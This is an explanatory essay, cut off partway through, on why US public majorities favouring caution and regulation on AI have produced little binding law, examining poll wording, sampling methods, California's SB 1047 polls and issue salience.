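# Public majorities for caution on AI and their limited effect on law

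## The argument from the gap between opinion and law

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries have found majorities who want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly or governments to regulate it more strictly. Over the same period, legislatures have passed few binding rules for the most capable systems. Some people who work on the dangers of AI conclude from this gap that public ignorance cannot be what holds back action, because most citizens already want caution and do not get it.

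In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. Sixty-four percent said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

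The lesson matters because people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have limited money and staff. If lawmakers are idle because the public does not know of the danger, it makes sense to inform the public. Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks how many people have heard that AI might cause human extinction, takes this view in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It thinks greater awareness makes regulation significantly more likely. If the public already knows, another film or advertising campaign would achieve little, and the money would do more in elections or lobbying.

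### Waiting for an alarm

Many people who put their hopes in awareness share the idea that groups fail to act because each member is waiting for a signal that everyone will recognise. Its best-known source is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things humans do.

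Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Eight groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone glances around while trying to seem calm and sees calm faces.

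A fire alarm breaks the deadlock, although Yudkowsky notes that it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives an example. Students arrive for a class, each knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told him so. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but now each student knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

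The extra steps matter when an act is safe only if others do it too. Leaving a smoky room is such an act, and so, perhaps, is a senator's speech in favour of halting a profitable industry. The students in the smoky room were all aware of the smoke. Similarly, a poll in which 64% say AI is moving too fast shows that many people share this concern, but not whether they know how many others do. Finding that out requires asking people what they believe about other people's beliefs (their second-order beliefs). A majority for caution therefore does not by itself refute the essay's view that people wait for a shared signal before acting.

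Yudkowsky himself claims that the signal will never come for AGI. Experts often fail to see that a breakthrough is close. In 1901, two years before the first flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. People can also disagree about what any milestone means. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers could conclude that machines had advanced or that chess was easier than it looked. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* makes the same point about Go, the Turing test and driving. People had once proposed all three as signs that AGI was near, but machines passed them and people still didn't generally agree that it was.

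Yudkowsky was writing mainly against researchers who put off safety work until AGI looked closer, and he advised them to act without waiting for an alarm. He adds a "law of continued failure", under which a system that is failing massively will not suddenly become competent the next time it is prodded. If this applies to legislatures, awareness campaigns may not help much either, since a legislature that ignores plain warnings today would probably mishandle louder ones. A reader commented on the essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, so a signal may do little unless people have rehearsed the response.

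In September 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models called publicly for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described a new urgency among some members of Congress, most of whom were about to leave town until after the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that "AI is serious" but ruled out a moratorium because he feared losing the American lead over China. More awareness at home would not remove that objection. But the weeks before an election are a poor time to test whether a warning can move Congress, and the Speaker's position does not show what the whole legislature would do.

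### The argument in premises

People usually put the argument from the gap in a sentence or two. Written out, it has a step that the short version leaves unsaid:

1. Majorities of citizens already know of AI's possible dangers and worry about them.
2. Binding law on advanced AI has barely moved.
3. If a lack of awareness were the binding constraint on law, the law would have moved once majorities knew and worried.
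4. So awareness is not the binding constraint.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. Most of the dispute is about the third, which assumes that the awareness is deep enough to count and has had enough time to take effect.

A binding constraint is the one obstacle whose removal would change the outcome, while easing any other first changes little. Much of the term's use outside mathematics comes from development economics, above all from *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005). Economists had been giving poor countries long lists of reforms. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik summed up the alternative, which is to find the most serious constraint and start there, because not all constraints bind equally. If a country's firms have good projects but cannot borrow, better schools will do little for growth until someone lends.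 Once credit flows, a shortage of skilled workers may become the next binding constraint. The 2008 version of *Growth Diagnostics* argues for this search on the grounds that reformers have little political capital and should use it where it counts, and that reasoning applies directly to AI policy.

The strength of the claim that "awareness is not the binding constraint" depends on how the conditions for passing a law combine. Let L be the chance of a law and x₁ to xₙ the conditions it depends on, each between 0 and 1. If L = min(x₁, …, xₙ), only the lowest condition matters, and raising any other leaves L unchanged. If L = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, they all matter, and how much each can increase L depends on how much room it has left to rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that awareness is 0.6 and the weight voters give the issue is 0.05. Raising awareness to 1 would multiply L by about 1.7, while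 raising the weight to just 0.1 would double it. Raising awareness would therefore help less, but still considerably. Politics is probably closer to the product than the minimum, so the claim is about which conditions to prioritize.

To test whether something is a binding constraint, researchers would ease it, hold everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the outcome changes. Nobody can do this cleanly to a country. Researchers can instead follow one country as awareness rises, compare places where awareness differs, or inform some randomly chosen citizens or lawmakers and not others. But other things also change over time, places differ in more than awareness, and an experiment that shifts opinions for a week may have no bearing on legislation. Awareness could also have been the binding constraint in 2022 but not now, in which case the people who spent those years raising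 it were right to do so but would be wrong to carry on as before.

### From hearing of a danger to a law

"The public is aware" and "the public wants a law" are different claims, and a good deal of muddle comes from sliding between them. Several links separate a citizen who has heard of a danger from a rule that binds a company:

- Awareness is having heard of AI and its possible dangers.
- Worry is thinking the dangers serious. Someone can know the argument for extinction risk in detail and find it silly.
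- Support is saying yes to a policy when a pollster proposes it.
- Salience is how much the issue weighs with a person compared with others, above all when voting.
- Votes or pressure are what people do about it, such as switching candidates, calling an office, giving money or marching.
- A bill is specific text with sponsors, which has to get through committee.
- Enactment, for a US federal law, takes both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

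The AP-NORC question about pace measures something between worry about AI and support for rules. A respondent who answers "too fast" has expressed unease without endorsing any rule, and may be thinking of job losses rather than loss of control over AI. The figure therefore supports premise 1 if worry is understood broadly, but it is much weaker evidence of worry about any particular danger.

Support drops off at every step between public opinion and law. A voter can favour strict rules on AI but choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. At the last step, a president can block a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Donald Trump remained opposed to regulation while lawmakers looked for a consensus. These steps do not always happen in order. Hearings on a bill can make people aware of a danger they had never considered,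 and a determined group of legislators can pass a law that the public hardly notices.

### Three readings of the gap

A law that has not moved fits several explanations equally well. What separates them is what each would lead one to expect elsewhere.

The main obstacle may be low salience, weak organisation or resistance from industry and party leaders, rather than a lack of awareness. The LessWrong essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that companies apply organised pressure to delay rules before anyone writes them, dilute them during drafting and unwind them after they pass, while public pressure, such as local moratoriums on data centres and protest marches, is disjointed. If this is right, further rises in awareness should change the law little. Places with similar opinions should end up with different laws, depending on who is organised there and how many people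 can block a bill. The law should change when opposing a rule starts to hurt politicians, even if public opinion stays the same.

Others think that awareness is wide but too shallow to affect the law. Almost everyone has heard of AI, but far fewer people have taken in the possibility of catastrophe. Existential Risk Observatory put that group at about a third of Americans. People may also have taken it in privately without realising that their neighbours have too. In either case, poll answers should shift when the wording changes or a question mentions costs, because few people have settled opinions. Deeper information should make people more worried, more willing to act and more likely to see the issue as important, and a vivid public event should do more than a leaflet. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, lists films it credits with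 such an effect, including the nuclear-war drama *The Day After* (1983) and the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006). On this view, raising awareness can still work as a strategy, but "awareness" has to mean more than having heard of the danger. The view also risks becoming impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that present awareness is too shallow. To be useful, it has to specify how deep awareness must be before the law would start to respond.

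Alternatively, the gap may be normal, since majorities often wait years for a law and AI is young as a mass political issue. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* makes this case with marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance, all of which had majority support long before politicians began turning them into bills. If AI is following the same course, its lag should resemble the lag on other issues with similar support, and bills should advance by stages without any great shift in opinion. Eleven bills leaving committee in one summer would fit the middle of such a process. But members of Congress still have no term limits and the United States still has no universal health insurance, and an indefinite delay is hard to distinguish from a refusal. Testing this explanation therefore also requires knowing how long majorities of this size usually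 wait for a law, and how often they never get one.

### How pollsters arrive at a figure

All three readings rely on polls, which use two main kinds of sample. For a probability sample, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so that every member has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC's respondents came from a standing panel that NORC recruits this way. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who sign up online, often for a reward.

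Random selection lets the pollster calculate a margin of error. About 95 of 100 repeated polls would land within that distance of the whole population's answer. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 0.98/√n, or 2.1 points for 2,140 respondents. AP-NORC published a margin of 2.9 points, which makes its sample about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. Much of such a loss in precision comes from weighting, which means counting some answers more than others because no sample matches the country exactly. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but 10% of respondents, each of their answers counts double. The result is less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer people. Weighting also corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, and, as the magazine Undark points out, even a weighted poll represents only people willing to answer a pollster.

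The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test of three probability panels and three opt-in samples. Pew asked all six the same questions, weighted them in the same way, and checked 28 of the results against government data. The average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the difference seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who say yes to nearly everything; in the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. Such respondents would inflate support in polls that propose a law and ask for a yes. If 8% of a sample agreed to anything, a policy with 25% genuine support would score 31%, while one with 80% would score just under 82%. The inflation is largest for drastic proposals that few people really back.

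Probability panels also have faults. All three in Pew's study overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that they attract people who care more about politics than most. This is a reason for caution with any estimate of how much voters care about AI. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* adds that opt-in polls predicted the 2020 presidential vote better than probability polls did.

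These errors are all far smaller than the 56-point gap between "too fast" and "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll. The wording of a question is a bigger worry, because the margin of error doesn't account for it. A pollster who asks only whether government should regulate AI will usually hear yes. A forced choice between stated alternatives, such as slower progress or a lead over China, is harder to answer and can leave a very different impression of the same public.

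## What Americans tell pollsters about the pace and regulation of AI

Between August 2023 and September 2026, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how fast AI should develop, how strictly government should regulate it, or which of two policies they preferred. The cautious answer led in all the national polls listed below, but the size of its lead and what respondents were asking for varied considerably with the question.

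Groups that favor regulating AI sponsored some of these polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for oversight of AI, paid for the poll in *Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation* (2023) and ran the one in its own *AI Toplines* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, asked about a pause. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants a crackdown on AI, included that result and one from the polling firm Ipsos in its compilation *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

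Other pollsters and sponsors had less reason to want that result. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that works to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in technology. Fox News hired a Democratic and a Republican firm to jointly run its polls, which were described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and Fox News (2026). The Economist paid for the question about pace in YouGov (2026), and YouGov asked the question about regulation in YouGov (2024) for itself. The polling firm Change Research published Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). The remaining polls come from research centres and universities: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*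 (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported.

| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | YouGov for AIPI (*Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation*) | 1,001 registered voters, opt-in | Should AI development slow down? | 72% prefer slowing |
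| Sept 2024 | YouGov | 2,267 adult citizens, opt-in; about half got the AI item | Should the AI industry be more regulated, less regulated or neither? | 72% more, 5% less |
| 2025 | Gallup with SCSP (Vigers and Lall) | US adults, probability panel | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
| Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute (Public Citizen) | US adults | Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% yes |
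| Dec 2025 | Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, random draw from voter file | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | US adults, probability panel | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
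| Mar 2026 | Ipsos (Public Citizen) | US adults | Does AI development need to slow down? | 66% agree |
| Apr 2026 | Change Research (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
| May 2026 | YouGov for The Economist | US adults, opt-in | Is AI moving too fast, too slowly or about right? | 71% too fast, 27% right, 2% too slowly |
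| May 2026 | Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, random draw from voter file | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | Three forced choices among mandatory standards, a temporary ban and no regulation | Standards over no regulation 78–8; standards over ban 66–21; ban over no regulation 63–17 |
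| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, probability panel | Has government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% right, 8% too much |
| Aug 2026 | Rutgers | US adults | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Sept 2026 | AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults, probability panel | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slowly |

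### Which changes over time are real

The difference between the 72% in the first row and the 64% in the last is not evidence that Americans have become less concerned. AIPI asked registered voters what they wanted to happen, while AP-NORC asked all adults how they judged the present speed, and the two polls used different kinds of samples.

Even polls that ask only about speed are hard to compare. In YouGov's poll of 9–11 May, 71% said "too fast", but YouGov (2026) reported only 65% for the poll that ended on 1 June. The three possible speeds account for 100% of respondents in the first poll but 88% in the second, so about one in eight respondents to the second gave some other answer, presumably "not sure". Among people who chose a speed, the share saying "too fast" was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second, so the apparent fall disappears.

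The same adjustment raises Pew's 63% to 75% and AP-NORC's 64% to 65%. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 59% said "too quickly", or 60% of those who chose a speed. In date order, the adjusted 2026 figures are 60%, 75%, 71%, 74% and 65%, a stable majority with no trend.

YouGov's question about industries is a better series because the pollster, wording and type of sample stayed much the same. Each respondent saw a random half of a list of industries and said whether each should be more regulated, less regulated or left alone. Support for more regulation of AI rose from 57% in February 2023 to 72% in September 2024. Views on most other industries hardly changed, so the rise was specific to AI. Support was practically unchanged at 71% in August 2025, according to YouGov's *Industry regulation*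 (2025). Only 512 people answered the AI question in that poll, which gives a margin of error of at least 4 points, but later polls leave little doubt that support had stopped rising.

Annenberg's two surveys are the other usable series on regulation. Annenberg asked largely the same people the same question in February–March and again in June–July 2026. The share saying government had done too little went from 65% to 68%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 points between the two waves, so the panel could detect a real shift.

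Two other poll series measure attitudes toward AI rather than views on policy, and they moved in different directions. In Fox News polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in two years, to 63% in December 2025. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes in its survey with Bentley University improved for two years before cooling in 2026. People can come to like a tool more while worrying more about its future effects. RealClearPolling also interprets Fox News polls as showing growing doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, because confidence fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. That fall may be noise, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points if each poll has a margin of 3.

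Annenberg also asked how much people had heard about AI. In spring 78% had heard at least a moderate amount, and in summer 76%. Heavy users of AI had heard the most in both waves, yet they were less likely than light users to say that government had done too little, by 10 points in spring and 7 in summer. Heavy users presumably like AI more than other people do, so the comparison does not show that information reduces support for rules, but it does make it harder to assume that hearing more about AI leads people to want a law.

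### Party, age and trust

Democrats are more cautious than Republicans in most of these polls, but majorities of both usually give the cautious answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap was smaller in YouGov's early May poll, at 77% to 68%. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping safety rules. In Annenberg's summer wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little", but people answering that question may also have been judging a government that Republicans run.

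Democrats and Republicans agree on regulating AI to an unusual degree among the industries YouGov lists. In August 2025, 76% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 87% and 30% for firearms.

Polls differ on whether older or younger Americans are more concerned about AI. YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, against 64% of those under 30, and Fox News found older voters more likely to call regulation urgent. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported more concern among the under-30s than among the over-60s in the AP-NORC poll, and Annenberg found little difference between age groups. Some of the disagreement may come from who joins online panels, but Fox News draws its sample from the voter rolls, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

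Neither party has most Americans' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said that neither party could do a good job. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of the issue, and 67% disapproved. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that, of eight issues, AI regulation had the largest share of respondents (24%) saying that Kamala Harris would have done about the same as Trump. Still, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought that Harris would have done better, so the issue is partisan, though less so than others.

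Voters also disagree about who should write the rules, even though eight in ten want care. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should regulate AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The support for the industry is odd, because 82% of voters in AIPI's 2023 poll said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Those who chose the industry may believe that only the companies understand the technology.

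### When caution has a price

Several pollsters have put the usual objection to regulation, that rules would slow American companies and help China, into the question itself.

Gallup asked people to choose between slower AI development and weaker rules, and 80% chose to keep the rules. Yet 79% of the same sample also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The wording may have increased support for the rules. It asked whether government should "maintain" or reduce them, which suggests that they already exist and makes reducing them the active choice. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind.

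In a Fox News poll that named China directly, about 80% still preferred care. In March 2025, Change Research asked voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and majorities in every party did. In April 2026, it asked whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. An overall majority still did, but among Republicans Swartz reports only that more favoured regulation than opposed it. The two questions differ too much to prove that Republicans changed their views, but they suggest that support is weaker when the stated downside is losing to China.

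These drawbacks are all national and rather distant. In the questions in the table, pollsters did not ask whether people would accept higher prices, a worse chatbot or a smaller pension fund in return for safer AI, and it would be unwise to assume that 80% would.

AIPI's June 2026 survey is the most useful here because it asked the same 1,007 people to choose between each pair of three policies. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts and the makers of AI models would face no new requirements. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protection against bioweapons and AI escaping human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

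Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose guardrails. They also preferred guardrails to a ban, by 66% to 21%. But they preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and even Republicans did so by 56% to 24%. A campaigner who published only the comparison between a ban and no regulation would make the public seem to want a halt.

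The 63% vote for a ban over no regulation overstates support for a ban. At most 21 of those 63 points can be people who also chose the ban over mandatory standards, so at least 42 points, or two-thirds, came from people who did not. AIPI, which favours regulation, reaches the same conclusion in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which describes the vote for the ban as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition.

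Another result in the survey seems to point the other way: 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Taken literally, this is also a conditional ban, but its threshold is further off than that of the ban that got 21%, and the survey offered respondents no alternative. Requiring companies to prove control first is also close to requiring a licence, and many of the 82% may have understood the statement that way.

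In two other forced choices in the survey, respondents preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and safety standards led by government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. It was lowest on a question about government testing that included critics' warnings of too much influence over private companies and slower American development.

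*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation conducted with 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, and experts from both sides had reviewed the text. The proposals concerned AI that makes decisions in fields such as hiring, banking and health care, so the results do not measure opinion on the most powerful models. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing. Still, 79% supported a compulsory government test before such a program could go into use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Overall support was 81% in 2024. This is some evidence that support for rules does not simply come from hearing one side.

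### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

Polling on California's Senate Bill 1047 is the clearest case of wording changing a result. The 2024 bill, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage. Supporters published polls showing that Californians wanted the bill, and opponents published one showing that they did not. An advocate and a critic later wrote a questionnaire together.

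The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which supported SB 1047, surveyed 1,000 Californians in July for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The opponents' poll, by Adam Rosenblatt of Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 likely voters in August. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) printed the question in full, and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the result. Colson of AIPI worked out the wording of the September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. That poll reached 1,018 likely voters, and AIPI reported the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

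| | Supporters' poll, July (AI Policy Institute) | Opponents' poll, August (Rosenblatt) | Joint poll, September (AI Policy Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | Create a state agency to decide how companies may develop AI; expose "small startup companies" to fines of tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
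| Case for | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | Red tape and "fear mongering"; companies would leave; small and open-source developers would suffer most | Companies might leave the state or country, taking investment and jobs | Harm to open-source AI would concentrate power in the industry |
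| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

(Open-source developers publish their models for others to use and modify.)

The opponents' question left out the bill's purpose, so a respondent who relied on it would learn that bureaucrats were going to fine startups but not that the bill concerned catastrophic harm. The reference to small startups was also misleading, because the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, according to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. The Chamber replied that the question took its language from the bill's provisions on penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a push poll, meaning a poll meant to plant an opinion rather than measure one.

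The question before it also mattered. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and were asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty per cent said very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that SB 1047 might drive the industry away.

AIPI's July question gave opponents as much space as supporters, but it helped the bill by describing what the bill demanded of companies and leaving out the new regulator. Later in the same survey, 74% supported the requirement for safety measures, while only 53% supported a new state division to oversee them and 34% weren't sure. An equally fair question that opened with the regulator would probably have got less support. The joint poll partly tested this with a question that mentioned the new board and the attorney general's lawsuits before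 either side's arguments. Support was 62%, about the same as in July.

That joint result is the best single estimate of opinion on the bill, but support fell as the interview continued. When the pollsters set out each side's arguments at greater length, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they also named people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The named supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the state legislature's majority, and the named critics included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Between the first question and the one with names, support fell by 18 points among Democrats, from 68% to 50%, and by 6 among Republicans. The questions weren't identical, so the names may not explain all of the fall, but a larger fall among Democrats is what one would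 expect if some of them took their lead from Pelosi.

### Why the wording moves the answer

Sincere respondents, like bogus ones, sometimes say yes too readily, whether from politeness, haste or the lack of a settled view. Pollsters call this agreement bias, and the Maryland survey shows how large it could be. Every argument against testing and auditing AI seemed convincing to at least 59% of respondents, and every argument for it to at least 77%. For any pair of opposing arguments, then, at least 36% found both convincing. Some of them were surely being open-minded, but a survey cannot easily separate open-mindedness from a habit of agreeing.

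The bias toward agreement has limits. In late May, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with several unattributed statements about AI, and majorities agreed with most of them, whether hopeful or critical. An exception was Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, with which only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. People will agree with a mild statement they haven't thought about, but most won't agree with that one. Forced choices reduce the problem because there is no "yes" to give, so AIPI's 78–8 result is stronger evidence than its 86% agreement that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed "off switch".

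Sponsors influence poll results mainly through which questions they ask and whether they publish the answers. Results on SB 1047 closely followed the sponsors' positions. Co-sponsors of the bill got the highest figures. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm found 77% support in California in May, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of voters nationally wanted Newsom to sign. AIPI found 59% support in July, 65% in early August (*Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*) and 70% later that month. The Chamber found 28% and, according to The American Prospect, did not at first publish the full results.

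A sponsor's interest doesn't prove a poll wrong, and its results can be checked against those of pollsters with different interests. On the national questions, AIPI's figures resemble those of Gallup and Fox News, neither of which campaigns for AI regulation.

Many people have no opinion on a particular AI policy until a pollster asks for one. They then build an answer from what comes to mind, and much of that comes from the question itself. In AIPI's July poll on SB 1047, 59% supported the bill and 22% were unsure. When the same people, who had read the arguments, were asked how their own representative should vote on it, 47% favoured a yes vote and 38% were unsure.

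General attitudes are somewhat more stable. Annenberg asked the same people twice, four months apart, what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking and 0 no relation. So people do have an underlying view of AI, but it shifts, and a good part of any one answer depends on the day they gave it.

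### Rules hold up and a halt does not

Americans support binding rules on AI in nearly every version of the question. They choose them over no regulation, voluntary review and standards that companies write themselves. Support also holds when the question mentions China, when respondents read the best arguments on the other side, and when a sceptic of regulation helps to write the question. It can drop from 80% to 59%, as in the Rutgers poll, where the alternative is minimal regulation to promote innovation, but the cautious side still leads by more than two to one. The exception is the Chamber's poll on SB 1047, where support collapsed because the question described a regulator and fines but left out the danger they were meant to address. This exception matters because industry can use the same description in advertisements during a real campaign.

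Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, and AIPI found 63% support for a temporary ban when the only other choice was no regulation. When mandatory standards were also an option, support for the ban fell to 21% of voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public would probably tolerate a pause if Congress offered nothing else, but most people would rather have enforceable safety standards.

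## How much AI matters to voters

Americans' preference for enforceable standards puts pressure on a legislator only if some of them would change their vote over it. A simple model shows why salience matters as much as support. Let B be how strongly a voter prefers the incumbent on everything except AI, d how much better the voter thinks the incumbent's position on AI is than the challenger's, and w the salience of AI, meaning the weight the voter gives it. The voter backs the incumbent if B + w × d is above zero, so AI changes the vote only when w × d has the opposite sign from B and is larger in size.

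That rarely happens, because most voters have a large B. In the Pew Research Center's July 2026 survey, only 3% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats planned to vote for the other party's candidate for Congress (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). For many voters d is also close to zero, and a voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI will vote on something else, even if they care a lot about AI. Thirty-nine percent did not know enough about their own representative to say whether they wanted that person re-elected, so they could hardly punish a vote on AI. And 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33% on the budget deficit and 21% on immigration.

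Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 of every 100 voters in a district want strict AI rules and the incumbent opposes them. Three of the 80 care enough to choose a candidate based on AI, and one of those three had planned to back the incumbent. The incumbent therefore loses one vote per 100 to the challenger, which changes the result only if the incumbent was expected to win by less than two points. If support rose from 80 to 90, the incumbent would lose another eighth of a vote per 100, whereas if the share of supporters who vote on AI doubled, the incumbent would lose one more vote per 100.

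Congressional staff also seem to doubt that AI will be a top issue for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to Americans in the November election. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties. Legislators whose staff believe this have little electoral reason to spend time on an AI bill, even if polls show support for regulation.

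Pollsters measure how much an issue matters to voters by asking people to name the most important problem in their own words, rank issues, rate each issue separately, or say what drove their vote. The resulting figures for AI in 2026 range from 1% to 56%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

### What people name without a prompt

Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the open-ended answers into categories (Gallup, 2026). The 2026 table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1% or less in every month from April to September. In October, the Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters a similar question. Inflation came first with 22%, and AI again had no category. Answers that fit no category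 totaled 2%, so AI's share was at most 2%, unless coders filed some answers about AI under the economy or another heading.

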